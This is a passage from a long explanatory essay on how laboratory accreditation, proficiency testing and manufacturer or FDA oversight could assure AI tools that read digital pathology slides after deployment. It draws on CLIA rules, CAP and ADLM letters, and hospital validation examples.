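# Laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing as a way to assure AI diagnostic tools in digital pathology after deployment

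## How laboratories are checked and what AI slide-reading tools do

A clinical pathology laboratory examines blood, cells and tissue from patients and reports its findings to the treating doctors. Doctors usually can't tell from a report that a result is wrong, so they and their patients depend on checks by the laboratory itself and by outside bodies. An authorised outside body accredits a laboratory after inspecting it and finding that it meets set quality requirements. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same test cases to many laboratories and grades their answers.

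Some laboratories now also use AI slide-reading tools, software that analyses scans of tissue slides to detect, grade, measure or predict disease. Before a tool is used clinically, someone, usually its maker, needs to validate it by showing that it performs well enough for its intended purpose. Its performance can later shift because the slides, scanners, patients, software or people's use of it change. This is usually called drift. Specialists disagree about who should look for drift and how. Some would extend laboratory accreditation and proficiency testing to the software, although the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers the US laboratory rules, has argued that image analysis by software is not laboratory testing. Others would rely on manufacturers and on device regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Still others would rather monitor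 live cases continuously than test at intervals.

### From biopsy to report

When a urologist takes needle biopsies of a man's prostate, laboratory staff put the tissue in a fixative, usually formalin, to halt decay. They embed it in wax, cut sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and lay these on glass slides. Tissue that thin is almost colourless, so staff stain it, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. To look for a particular protein, they may use immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies attach a coloured marker to it.

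In a conventional laboratory, a pathologist then examines the slide under a microscope. A digital laboratory instead scans the entire slide to produce a high-resolution file called a whole-slide image. The pathologist reads the image on a screen, and an AI tool may analyse the same file. Depending on the product, the pathologist sees the tool's output before reading the image, while reading it, or afterwards as a second check.

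Two laboratories can produce rather different images of the same tumour. Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024), in *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, list differences in slide preparation, staining protocols and reagents, scanners, file formats and scan quality. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, add fixation and warn that such variation can make a tool perform less well when it moves from one site to another.

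The last step is the report. *Analytic Systems*, in the eCFR (the US government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), requires a qualified person to sign every tissue pathology report. If a computer generates the signature, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must authorise it. At least formally, then, a person reviews an AI tool's output before it becomes a diagnosis. Much of the disagreement is about whether to see the tool as an instrument inside the laboratory's test or as an aid to a doctor's judgement.

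### The kinds of tool

Yousef and colleagues group the tools by purpose, regardless of computing method. The best known kind detects cancer. Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in September 2021, marks the area of a prostate biopsy image most likely to contain cancer, so that the pathologist can re-examine that area if the first reading missed it. It was the first AI tool for detecting prostate cancer in biopsies that the FDA authorised, according to RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*.

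Grading tools estimate how aggressive a tumour looks, for example by assigning Gleason patterns to prostate cancer. No such tool seems to be among the authorised US products that the consultancy Innolitics counted up to April 2026. They are common in Europe and Britain, where Matthews and colleagues found 26 AI products for H&E slides. Of these, 18 were mainly for detecting tumours or other features, and 12 of those 18 also graded or quantified what they found.

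Biomarker scoring tools, an older type, measure how strongly a tumour stains for a protein that guides treatment. The FDA cleared one of them, the Ventana Image Analysis System, for the protein HER2 in 2005. Some newer tools predict a biomarker from the ordinary H&E slide, without the special stain, and five of the 26 products in the European review do this.

Prognostic tools estimate how a disease will progress or who will benefit from a treatment. ArteraAI Prostate combines a biopsy image with clinical data to predict whether a patient will benefit from hormone-lowering therapy. The FDA authorised it through the "De Novo" route for novel devices (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

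Triage tools move urgent or suspicious cases to the front of the queue or flag cases that may need further tests. The Innolitics list contains no whole-slide product that is clearly a triage tool. The nearest recent clearance is for an AI-assisted quality-control program, which helps run the laboratory but does not look for disease. It belongs to a set of products meant to make digital images more consistent (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products*, 2026).

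Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) lists seven algorithms authorised in the US to analyse whole-slide images. Four are stain-scoring systems from 2004 to 2009. The other three are Paige Prostate, ArteraAI Prostate and Ibex's Galen Second Read, a prostate tool from January 2025. Hologic's system for reading Pap tests, authorised in January 2024, falls under a separate heading because it examines loose cells, not tissue. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) examined four submissions and found that all of them presented the product as support for the pathologist, not a replacement, and that the FDA had cleared all four products for use with the same Philips scanner.

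That supporting role makes the tools harder to grade, because the result depends on both the software and the reader. Yousef and colleagues describe a controlled study in which three pathologists read 167 images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. With AI help, their mean sensitivity, the share of true cancers they caught, rose from 81.2% to 93.2%, and their mean time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds. The overall difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study also included only three pathologists working under study conditions, and others might have used the software differently.

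Routine use in 2026 is still limited, at least in the United States. The number of laboratories with digital images to analyse is a better guide to use than the number of authorised products, because what companies may sell can differ widely from what laboratories run. Innolitics reports that most US laboratories still make their primary diagnoses from glass slides and scan slides only for consultations, teaching and selected computational work. More products are on sale in Europe, but Matthews and colleagues found limited public evidence for them at the time of their study. Makers had certified 24 of the 26 products themselves under the older European rules, and only 11 had a peer-reviewed validation study on outside data.

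### Who needs a certificate

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) are the basis for checking laboratories in the United States. Congress enacted the law on October 31, 1988, to ensure accurate and reliable testing in all laboratories, whether or not they serve Medicare and Medicaid patients. The first implementing regulations followed on February 28, 1992, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

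The eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* broadly defines a laboratory as any facility that examines material from the human body, including by pathological examination, to provide information for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease or for assessing health. Facilities that only collect, prepare or mail specimens are not included. A laboratory needs a CLIA certificate unless its state runs a licensing programme that CMS has approved as equally strict or stricter. The rules also exempt forensic testing, research laboratories that report no results on individual patients, and certain federally certified drug-testing laboratories.

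A laboratory that performs only very simple "waived" tests, such as dipstick urinalysis, gets a certificate of waiver and is not routinely inspected. Most others need either a certificate of compliance, which follows an inspection by CMS or its agent (often a state agency), or a certificate of accreditation, which requires accreditation by a private nonprofit body that CMS has approved. The most prominent of these bodies for pathology is the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose *CAP Accreditation Checklists* (2025) already include whole-slide imaging and digital image analysis.

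An accrediting body seeking approval must give CMS a detailed comparison of its requirements with CLIA's. It must also describe how and how often it inspects laboratories, how it follows up on deficiencies and complaints, and what it does when a laboratory fails proficiency testing. CMS approves the body only if its requirements, taken as a whole, are at least as stringent as CLIA's. Each approval lasts no more than six years. An approved body must notify CMS within 30 days of suspending or withdrawing a laboratory's accreditation, and within 10 days of finding a deficiency that puts patients in immediate jeopardy.

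### Checks before and during use

Most of a laboratory's technical duties apply to its test systems, which the regulations define as the instructions, instrumentation, equipment, reagents and supplies needed to perform an examination and generate a result. The definition does not list software. A workgroup reporting to the federal advisory committee on CLIA proposed adding the algorithm that generates a result, in the CDC's *CLIAC Reg Assmt WG Final Report 2024* (2024), but the definition was unchanged in August 2026. How far the duties below apply to an AI tool is therefore open to interpretation.

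A laboratory that introduces an unmodified, FDA-authorised test system must verify its performance before reporting any patient's result. The laboratory must show that it can achieve accuracy, precision (whether repeated runs agree) and a reportable range comparable to the manufacturer's figures, and it must confirm that the manufacturer's normal values suit its patients. CMS guidance lets the manufacturer supply a procedure and samples and help with the work, but the laboratory must still perform the verification, and its director must approve the procedure.

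A laboratory that modifies an FDA-authorised system, or uses one the FDA has not authorised, must do more. It must in effect validate the system itself, establishing performance figures that include the smallest amount the test can detect, the substances that interfere with it, and any other characteristic the test depends on.

Verification and validation happen before the first patient result, and quality control continues afterward. On each day that a laboratory examines patient specimens, it must also run controls, which are samples with known answers. A measurement needs two controls at different concentrations, and a yes-or-no test needs one positive and one negative. Staff must handle the controls exactly as they handle patient specimens, and may not report patient results until the controls are within limits. These checks are meant to catch immediate failures and to track accuracy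 and precision over time. If no control material exists for a test, the laboratory must find another way to do both.

In tissue pathology, the specific control rules concern the stain. Staff must check immunohistochemical stains for positive and negative reactions each time they use them. For other special stains, they must process a control slide of known reactivity alongside the patient's slides. A control slide that stains properly is good evidence that the chemistry worked that day, but it does not show whether the pathologist or a program read the patient's slide correctly.

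### Proficiency testing and its scoring

Quality control uses samples whose answers the laboratory already knows. In proficiency testing, an outside organiser sends the samples and does not tell the laboratory the answers. In *External quality assessment and proficiency testing*, Hall treats proficiency testing as one form of external quality assessment, which also includes site visits and the rechecking of slides by a reference laboratory. Hall notes that for an immunohistochemistry test, the organiser can grade the stained slide, the pathologist's reading of it, or both. This choice can affect the result, because a laboratory can misread a slide that it stained well.

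CLIA's rules for handling proficiency testing samples are meant to make the test resemble ordinary work. The staff who normally do the testing must examine the samples within the regular workload, by routine methods, and no more often than they would a patient's sample. They may not discuss results with other laboratories before the submission deadline. A laboratory that deliberately sends its samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certification for at least a year. Proficiency testing is required only for the laboratory's primary method at the time. If regulators extended the scheme to AI tools on the same terms, software used as a second reader might not be covered.

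The usual pattern for regulated tests, meaning those the regulations list by name, is at least five samples per testing event and three events a year at roughly equal intervals. The pass mark is 80%, so with five equally weighted samples a laboratory can get one wrong and still pass. The exceptions run in both directions:

- Mycobacteriology, which covers tuberculosis and its relatives, needs only two events a year. The Wadsworth Center's *Proficiency Testing Frequency*, from New York State's health department, repeats this and gives three for all other tests.
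- The pass mark is 100% for ABO and Rh blood typing, for detecting unexpected antibodies and for compatibility testing before transfusion, where one error can kill.
- People who read Pap smears take an individual test once a year, with a pass mark of 90%.

These pass marks come from the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. A score below the mark is "unsatisfactory", and the laboratory must correct the problem and document what it did. A laboratory scores zero if it misses an event without an accepted excuse or returns results late. Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, is "unsuccessful" and can lead to sanctions. For an initial unsuccessful performance, CMS may order training or technical help instead, unless patients are in immediate jeopardy, the laboratory has a poor record, or it cannot show that it has acted on the problem. A laboratory that loses its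 certification for a test this way must wait at least six months and pass two events in a row before CMS will consider reinstating it.

Proficiency testing needs a reference standard, the answer that graders take as correct. In bacteriology, for instance, the organiser compares each response with the answer given by at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or by at least 80% of all participants. If neither group reaches that level of agreement, the organiser may leave the sample ungraded. Hall points out that grading by consensus can go wrong when many laboratories make the same mistake.

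Most tissue diagnosis falls outside this system. In pathology, federal proficiency testing covers only gynaecological cytology (Pap smears). No federal rule requires a laboratory to take a graded test in diagnosing prostate cancer from a biopsy, with or without software. The eCFR's *Evaluation of proficiency testing performance* does require laboratories to verify, at least twice a year, the accuracy of any test or procedure that is not on the regulated list. It doesn't specify a number of cases or a pass mark, or require an outside grader. Having a colleague re-read a batch of old slides would plausibly satisfy it. An accrediting body may require more, and Hall reports that CAP-accredited laboratories must take part in a suitable proficiency test where one exists.

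### Inspection and corrective action

Under the eCFR's *Inspection*, CMS or its agent inspects a laboratory before issuing a certificate of compliance and may return every two years or at another interval CMS thinks necessary. Inspectors can interview staff, observe them during every phase of testing, copy records, and have the laboratory test samples while they watch. A laboratory that refuses could lose its certificate and its Medicare and Medicaid payments.

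Accrediting bodies carry out the routine inspections of accredited laboratories. The regulations set no fixed interval for these inspections, but CMS compares an accrediting body's inspection frequency with the federal one before approving that body. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for a certificate of accreditation*, a certificate lasts at most two years. Both provisions push accreditors towards the same two-year cycle.

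CMS also checks the accreditors. It inspects a sample of accredited laboratories itself and calculates a "rate of disparity", the share in which it found serious noncompliance that the accreditor had probably missed. In the regulations' worked example, federal inspectors visit 200 laboratories and find serious noncompliance in 60. The accreditor had cited comparable problems in 22 of those, and the problems in the other 38 were probably there when it visited, so the rate of disparity is 38 out of 200, or 19%.

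When any of these checks reveals a fault, the laboratory must take corrective action and document it. The requirements are most demanding after a failed control, when the laboratory must review every patient result from the failed run, and every result since the last acceptable run, to see whether the fault affected them. Running controls daily limits how many patients a fault can affect before the laboratory has to investigate. Proficiency tests, held three times a year, and accuracy checks, held twice a year, are months apart.

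### ISO 15189

Outside the United States, many laboratories seek accreditation to ISO 15189, the international standard for quality and competence in medical laboratories. The 2022 edition requires a laboratory to take part in external quality assessment, proficiency testing or some other comparison between laboratories for every test it provides, including digital pathology, according to Mitchell in *The challenges of creating an EQA scheme for digital pathology*. The American rules, CLIA, make proficiency testing compulsory only for the tests they list.

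This requirement formally fills the gap that CLIA leaves in tissue diagnosis, but laboratories may have no scheme to join. Mitchell, who manages a scheme at UK NEQAS CPT, a British provider of external assessment for tissue laboratories, wrote that no suitable scheme for digital pathology was yet available and that the organisation's own was at a pre-pilot stage. Laboratories without a scheme can still meet the requirement by exchanging slides or images and comparing answers, but no organiser chooses the cases or decides the correct result.

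## The case for treating AI as part of the laboratory test

Pathologists who want laboratories to oversee AI argue that the tissue, stain, scanner, algorithm and pathologist form one test system. Software that looks for cancer in a prostate biopsy analyzes an image that depends on how the laboratory fixed, cut, stained and scanned the tissue. A pathologist then accepts or overrules the output. A fault at any step can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and the laboratory is usually the only party that sees every step. These pathologists therefore think the laboratory director, who already answers for the rest of the system, should also answer for the algorithm.

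The College of American Pathologists (CAP) officially stated this position in *CAP Response to FDA Measuring and Evaluating AI Performance*, a letter of December 1, 2025, to the FDA, which had asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. CAP has a stake in the answer because it accredits laboratories, runs proficiency tests and represents pathologists.

CAP argues mainly by analogy with conventional tests, which also drift. Accredited laboratories deal with this by running controls, tracking performance, correcting faults and managing changes to the test system, and CAP thinks AI tools need the same treatment. It also argues that FDA authorisation can't settle whether a tool works in a particular laboratory. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence, but a laboratory can still harm patients by using an authorised device badly. CLIA requires the laboratory to show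 that it can get comparable results itself and keep getting them.

Judging the software alone could miss errors, as a hypothetical teaching case from the College of American Pathologists (CAP) shows. In CAP's 2019 *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, a tool sorts cervical biopsies into six categories, from normal to invasive cancer. It labels one biopsy "benign reactive", which is the right choice of the six, but the slide contains cells that suggest herpes infection, which is not among the categories. A pathologist who relied on the label could miss the infection. A reviewer would then mark the laboratory's final report wrong, even though the algorithm's answer would be graded correct.

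Pathologists can catch errors more easily with some AI tools than with others. CAP notes in its letter that when software marks cancer on an image, the pathologist can look at the same spot and judge whether the cells are malignant. When software predicts from the slide that a prostate cancer carries a particular mutation, nobody can confirm that by eye, and the laboratory has to pay for a molecular test. Predictions from prognostic tools such as ArteraAI Prostate seem even harder to check, because the outcome may be years away. The pathologist's signature on these kinds of predictions makes someone accountable for them but provides little check on whether they are right.

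### What CAP would carry over from existing tests

CAP told the FDA that the schedule for existing laboratory tests would also suit AI, with daily quality control, a proficiency test or other accuracy check at least twice a year, and calibration verification every six months. To verify calibration, staff run samples of known value across the range that an instrument reports and check that its readings are still correct. This is easy to picture for software that scores the strength of a stain, but the range is less clear for software that highlights suspicious areas, and CAP does not address it.

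At least one hospital has tried something similar. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) describes the routine at the University of Pittsburgh, where staff run daily controls on a tool that quantifies immunohistochemical stains. Every month they also compare the output of that tool and others, including one that assists with prostate cancer diagnosis, with each tool's original output. For the prostate tool and one that finds acid-fast bacilli (the group that includes tuberculosis), they keep a standard set of cases with known answers, and they aim to check performance in practice at least every six months. Matthew Hanna, who is on the faculty there and chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that specialists agree on the need for monitoring but have not settled the interval or the method. Pittsburgh wrote its own procedures because there was no formal guideline. If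 a laboratory uses a stored image as its control, it tests the software but not that day's staining.

In a letter to the US health department on February 23, 2026, the College of American Pathologists (CAP) offered its accreditation and proficiency testing programmes as "a model for evaluating, monitoring, and safely deploying AI-enabled tools" (*CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI Final*, 2026). CAP accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, so the inspectors, paperwork and routine of inspection already exist. It also wants laboratories to monitor AI at least as often as they monitor conventional tests, and suggests that CLIA could inform quality goals for AI in other medical specialties, where the law does not directly apply.

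The College of American Pathologists (CAP) had already qualified the proficiency-testing part of this offer, warning the FDA that AI depends more than most tests do on the statistical details of local data. A tool might therefore do well on an outside organiser's cases but badly on the laboratory's own, and the outside test might not detect local drift. CAP proposed that laboratories also monitor local performance and the stability of local inputs, for example by tracking the share of positive results and investigating unexplained changes. This is a notable concession from a leading provider of proficiency tests, and it makes CAP's case depend more on laboratories' internal checks than on external testing.

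The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional body for laboratory scientists and physicians, is more confident about outside testing. In its own letter to the FDA, ADLM proposed continuing external quality assessment for AI, similar to CLIA's proficiency testing. It thought this would be particularly useful for tools that adapt over time or would cost too much to check regularly against patient outcomes. ADLM also wants laboratories to evaluate any AI tool that forms part of a laboratory test and could influence the result or its interpretation, roughly as they evaluate the test itself. The details would vary with the kind of tool, how it can fail and how much harm an error could do.

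Some support comes from outside the laboratory professions. Judy Wawira Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, told Albert that laboratory staff could be well suited to improving how hospitals govern AI because they have experience with heavy regulation. But Gichoya also wants hospitals to move away from "snapshots" of a model's performance, which arguably include periodic laboratory checks.

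### How far the director's responsibility would go

A laboratory director can answer for an AI tool only if the manufacturer has described it adequately. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) wants manufacturers to disclose the data they used for development, the tool's performance and limitations, and whether it stays fixed or keeps updating after installation. It has asked the FDA to require verification instructions on the label, with target figures clearly related to clinical performance. It also wants manufacturers to release case-by-case tables from their validation studies, showing how the software and human experts did on the same slides, so that laboratories can compare their own results. Treating AI as part of the laboratory test thus depends on good work by manufacturers and the FDA, and CAP calls the roles of the FDA and CLIA "complementary".

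CAP is less willing to have the laboratory bear all legal responsibility. It argues that developers should share liability with physicians for harm that originates in the model, because developers know how they designed it. It also asked the health department to repeal a rule that holds physicians accountable for discrimination by AI tools that support decisions about patients, arguing that vendors are better able to detect it.

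These requests are in slight tension with the claim that the director should oversee the whole system. The two can be partly reconciled, because a director can measure how the tool performs on local patients but can't inspect the training data or redesign the model. Still, testing on local patients is one of the few ways to find out that a tool does worse for a particular group in that hospital. If CAP thinks laboratories are poorly equipped to notice such a difference, that counts against relying on them for assurance more generally.

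The director may not have chosen the software either. CAP notes that health systems usually leave such decisions to a committee, which may not include a pathologist. CAP's AI Studio, a simulated digital workplace where pathologists can try out tools, is partly meant to let them form a view before the hospital buys.

### What an inspector can ask to see

College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspectors work from checklists of requirements. CAP's *Laboratory General Checklist* (2016) says that they read records, observe work, ask questions and look further where something seems wrong. It also says they use the edition CAP sent the laboratory when it applied or reapplied, which may not be the latest. CAP updates the checklists annually, according to its *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025), and released the 2025 edition that December.

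That edition has no separate heading for AI. The closest is "digital image analysis", which the College of American Pathologists lists under anatomic pathology. In 2016 the College defined it as computer-assisted detection or quantification of specific features in an image. A program that detects cancer or scores stains fits that definition well. A program that predicts whether a patient will benefit from a drug fits it less well, because it forecasts the patient's response rather than reporting a feature of the image.

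AI was nevertheless on the minds of the people who revised the digital pathology section. Newitt (2026), in CAP's magazine, quotes Karen Roush of the checklists committee, who gave keeping up with changes in algorithms and AI as one reason for the revision. In the College of American Pathologists' *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025), a podcast episode, Earle Collum, who chairs its accreditation council, described the main changes. Drawing on these accounts and on CAP's letters, an inspector visiting a digital laboratory that uses AI could ask for:

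- Records showing that the laboratory validated or verified each new test, instrument and method before using it on patients. The director must ensure this, and CAP told both the FDA and the health department that the duty covers AI and machine-learning algorithms.
- Evidence that every scanned slide stays linked to the right patient's identifiers as it moves between systems.
- Evidence that the laboratory has validated or verified any images or data it transmits elsewhere.
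- Quality-management records on matters such as system downtime, failed scans, and comparisons between diagnoses from glass and from digital images.
- Patient reports that identify where a remote pathologist read the case, by address or by a code. An inspector could check this by pulling a sample of reports.

Only the validation records directly concern the algorithm. A log of failed scans can reveal a faulty scanner, and a comparison of glass and digital readings shows whether pathologists reach the same diagnosis with both, but neither shows whether the software flagged the right part of the slide. To learn how the tool had performed since its introduction, an inspector would have to rely on CAP's general requirements for controls and twice-yearly accuracy checks, and on how the laboratory chose to apply them to software.

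The edition also contains a new item on risk management, GEN.20315, under which laboratories should identify, control and monitor risks before they cause problems. It seems well suited to AI, since a laboratory could consider in advance the possible effects of changing a stain or scanner. But Newitt (2026), in *2025 checklist*, explains that CAP has labelled the item "phase zero", whereas most items are phase one or two. For now, CAP is using it to educate laboratories and collect data, not as an accreditation requirement, so a laboratory could keep its accreditation without formally assessing the risks of its AI tool.

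CAP also added an "AI disclaimer" to the 2025 checklists, but it concerns copyright rather than diagnostic software. Collum explained that CAP doesn't want people to use AI to summarise, reword or otherwise manipulate the checklist text.

### What laboratories must do and what experts advise

Laboratories must check a tool before they use it on patients, but they have wide discretion over how they do so. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) explained in its teaching case that neither CAP nor CLIA specifies the number of specimens or the acceptable results, and that the medical director decides both. In the example, the manufacturer had tested its cervical tool on 2,000 biopsies. The laboratory tested it on 200 and found 96% sensitivity and 91% specificity (the share of cancer-free cases that the tool correctly cleared) for the most serious categories. The tool passed because the director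 had set minimums of 95% and 85%, but it could have failed with a higher minimum for specificity.

Some of CAP's advice goes beyond the rules. Albert reports that a "full validation" is necessary even for software that the FDA has authorised, although CLIA requires only verification if the laboratory uses the system unmodified. CAP's 2016 checklist also distinguishes the two, but pathologists often use "validation" for both, so it isn't always clear which they mean. Nicholas Spies, a member of CAP's AI committee, told Albert that laboratories should be at least as rigorous with AI as with an ordinary test until better guidance exists. Spies thinks even that might miss biases, unusual cases, or problems caused by changes in the patient population.

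CAP has a detailed guideline for validating whole-slide imaging, which Parwani, Reid and colleagues updated from a 2013 version. It recommends that laboratories use at least 60 cases for each application, such as H&E sections of fixed tissue, and another 20 to cover immunohistochemistry or other special stains, according to Guideline Central's summary, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (2021). The cases should reflect the range and difficulty of routine work. The aim is to check whether a pathologist reaches the same diagnosis from a screen as from a microscope. CAP's teaching case suggests using the same approach for algorithms, but 60 cases may be too few to estimate reliably how often an algorithm misses cancer.

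Albert describes a validation that shows the problem, done by the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston before it introduced Ibex's prostate tool in early 2025. Harshwardhan Thaker, the interim head of pathology, and colleagues chose 318 slides, 214 benign and 104 malignant, including small tumours, unusual cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer. Thaker re-read every slide to confirm the original diagnosis, which served as the reference standard. The software rated 91% of the malignant slides as having a high likelihood of cancer and the rest as medium. It also rated two benign slides as high.

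The department reported 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity, but it used a different cut-off for each. It counted both high and medium ratings as positive for sensitivity, but only high ratings for specificity. Sensitivity falls to 91% if only high ratings count. Specificity with medium ratings included can't be calculated from Albert's account, because it doesn't give the number of benign slides that the software rated medium.

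A tool could also catch every malignant slide in this sample and still miss a fair number in practice. If it misses a proportion *p* of malignant slides, its chance of catching all 104 is (1 − *p*)^104. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.8%, so a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to roughly one in 35. A laboratory that followed the 60-case minimum and included 30 cancers could get a perfect score from a tool that misses nearly one in ten. The uncertainty would be greater if several slides came from the same patient. Even so, Galveston's exercise was considerably larger than the minimum for slide imaging, and it would probably have exposed a tool that was failing badly on local slides.

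Galveston also shows why a laboratory may know things about a tool's use that its maker does not. Thaker described the software as solely a "second look", but it also analyses slides overnight, and one pathologist uses its ratings to decide which slides to examine first, so that any extra stains can be ordered before the late-morning deadline. Pathologists still read every slide later, but a falsely low rating could delay a diagnosis by a day, and a validation that considered only the final diagnosis would not detect the delay.

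*Recommendation statement for the validation implementation and clinical application of artificial intelligence*, written by Gondim, Garcia and colleagues for the Digital Pathology Association in 2026, gives more specific advice. It recommends validating the scanning process separately from the algorithm, and validating the algorithm for each scanner that will feed it images. To add a scanner without repeating the entire study, a laboratory or developer can scan the same slides on the new machine and on one for which the algorithm is already validated, then check whether the algorithm's results match. The statement also calls for setting the minimum amount of tissue and the maximum number of image flaws an algorithm can tolerate, and for quality control that can detect a faulty batch of slides.

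Validating the scanner and the algorithm separately is compatible with treating them as a single test system, because the algorithm is still tested on images from the scanner it will work with. Separate validation of the scanner also helps a laboratory find out which component is at fault when results are poor. The advice could be expensive for some US laboratories. A laboratory that used one of the tools cleared only with a Philips scanner on another make would probably be modifying an authorised system, and would then have to do the fuller validation that CLIA requires. The recommendations are not binding, but an inspector or an insurer could well come to treat them as the norm.

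New York State, which issues its own laboratory permits, has binding standards for digital slides but not for algorithms. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) requires a laboratory to validate that its images include all the cells and tissue fragments visible on the glass slide, so that a licensed pathologist can reach a result from them. The laboratory's director must approve the validation, and the laboratory must be able to rescan a slide if the pathologist asks. Only the accompanying guidance mentions AI, saying that algorithms used to aid diagnosis "may require approval" from the FDA.

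Laboratories had little success getting that sentence clarified. The New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Pathology Standards* (2026) records a request to delete it because a pending lawsuit over the FDA's authority could soon make it inaccurate. The department kept the sentence and replied that "may" indicates a possibility. The standards took effect on February 12, 2026, and do not give the state's view on how to validate an algorithm.

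### Whether a laboratory can buy a proficiency test for AI

Commercial proficiency testing for AI slide-reading tools seems to be at an early stage. *Artificial Intelligence Pathology Resources*, from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), mentions a work group that is developing examples of AI use which "may evolve into PT [proficiency testing] programs". In its February 2026 letter, CAP presented its existing programmes as a model but named no proficiency test for AI that a laboratory could order. The UK NEQAS CPT scheme that Mitchell described was not ready either. ADLM's request to the FDA for an external scheme also suggests that its members did not have an adequate one. Pathologists use CAP's AI Studio to explore tools before adopting them, not to compare their laboratory's accuracy with others'.

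A laboratory accredited by the College of American Pathologists (CAP) must use alternative assessment if it has no suitable proficiency testing scheme. CAP defined this in 2016 as another way to determine whether results are reliable when, for example, no commercial proficiency test exists. For an AI tool, a laboratory might run a batch of past cases through the software twice a year and compare the output with the signed diagnoses. This would test the tool on local slides, which CAP considers important for AI, but the laboratory would be choosing the cases and grading its own results.

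### Laboratories with few staff or few slides

Many laboratories may not be able to do this work well. Galveston's pathologists had been diagnosing from digital slides since 2021, and the department had an archive and a senior pathologist willing to re-read 318 slides. Pittsburgh has a centre for computational pathology and AI. But CAP also accredits the laboratory of a 68-bed public hospital in Silver City, New Mexico. A laboratory of that size would probably struggle to assemble a hundred prostate cancers, let alone enough rare variants to learn where a tool fails. If it still diagnosed from glass, it would also have to scan the slides just for this purpose.

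The best answer from the College of American Pathologists (CAP) is that small laboratories already run tests whose science they haven't mastered. CAP told the FDA that experts write the guidelines and generalists follow them "without being expert chemists, immunologists, or statisticians". This fairly describes much routine testing, but not yet AI, because the AI guidelines are unfinished. In December 2025, CAP's AI committee was still working on an implementation guide, which it planned to submit to a journal during 2026. Hanna and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that there was too little evidence for formal guidelines on evaluating AI models, though Hanna told Albert a year later that the field was close to having enough. CAP also told the FDA that it was difficult to identify monitoring practices that would work across laboratories.

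Manufacturers could take on some of the work, since CMS lets them supply samples and a procedure for verification, but the laboratory would then depend on the company whose product it is checking. In a separate letter to the health department, ADLM said that laboratory staff need enough data and information about the model from developers to verify it, and that independent evaluation is difficult otherwise. It asked for federal guidance on validation and for a clear division of duties between laboratories, developers and healthcare organisations. The trade magazine The Pathologist, discussing the Digital Pathology Association's recommendations, stresses early investment in people, workflows and computing as well as in scanners and software.

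CAP also wants the government to help pay for high-quality validation datasets drawn from many kinds of laboratory. These would be useful for rare cancers, which a small laboratory might see once in several years. They can't replace local verification, though, because a tool that performs well on a national dataset may still perform poorly on slides from a laboratory with an unusual stain. The laboratory would need to test the tool on its own slides to find out.

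Without a minimum standard, the capacity problem is easy to overlook. A director with few staff can set modest limits, test a few dozen slides and sign the record. An inspector can confirm that the study exists and that the director approved it, but would have little basis for rejecting it as too small. A laboratory short of staff and slides could therefore pass inspection with a weak validation. A small laboratory could instead send its biopsies to a larger one that has already validated the tool on its own stains and scanner. Sending the tissue before it is cut and stained would remove most of the variation between the two laboratories, although differences in fixation would remain.

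## The case for leaving assurance to manufacturers and device regulators

The manufacturer of an AI slide-reading tool knows how it built the model, which slides it used for training and where the tool did badly in testing, while a laboratory knows only what the manufacturer discloses. A manufacturer with many customers could also notice that its tool has begun to flag too many slides at hospitals that use a certain scanner, when each hospital alone would see only an unusual week of results. It can then correct the software for every customer at once. The law already requires manufacturers to handle complaints and report serious harm. If laboratories did this work instead, many directors would each repeat it with fewer slides and less knowledge of the product.

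Many hospitals also want manufacturers to do this work. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations. According to MedTech Dive, the association argued that hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in opaque models, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor them. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not clinicians, to be responsible.

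AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, opposes handing the task to outside "assurance labs". It warns that they could duplicate the FDA's oversight, raise costs, put data and intellectual property at risk, and misjudge devices they don't understand well, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed Unveils AI Policy Roadmap to Guide Medtech Regulation and Innovation*. Much of this would apply equally to an organiser of proficiency tests, which, like the labs, would grade AdvaMed's members.

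### What the FDA reviewed for Paige Prostate

Few laboratories could produce the evidence that a regulator can obtain from a manufacturer. According to the FDA's decision summary for Paige Prostate, reproduced by Innolitics, Paige.AI trained the software on 33,543 slide images, mostly or entirely from one US centre. The software classifies each slide as suspicious or not suspicious for cancer, and marks a single point on each suspicious one.

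Paige.AI first tested the software alone on 728 slides, each from a different patient. The slides came from the US centre and 217 other sites around the world. The software detected cancer and marked the right place on 294 of 311 cancer slides, a sensitivity of 94.5%. It classified nine of the remaining 17 as benign, and on the other eight it detected cancer but marked the wrong place. It correctly classified 392 of 417 benign slides, a specificity of 94.0%.

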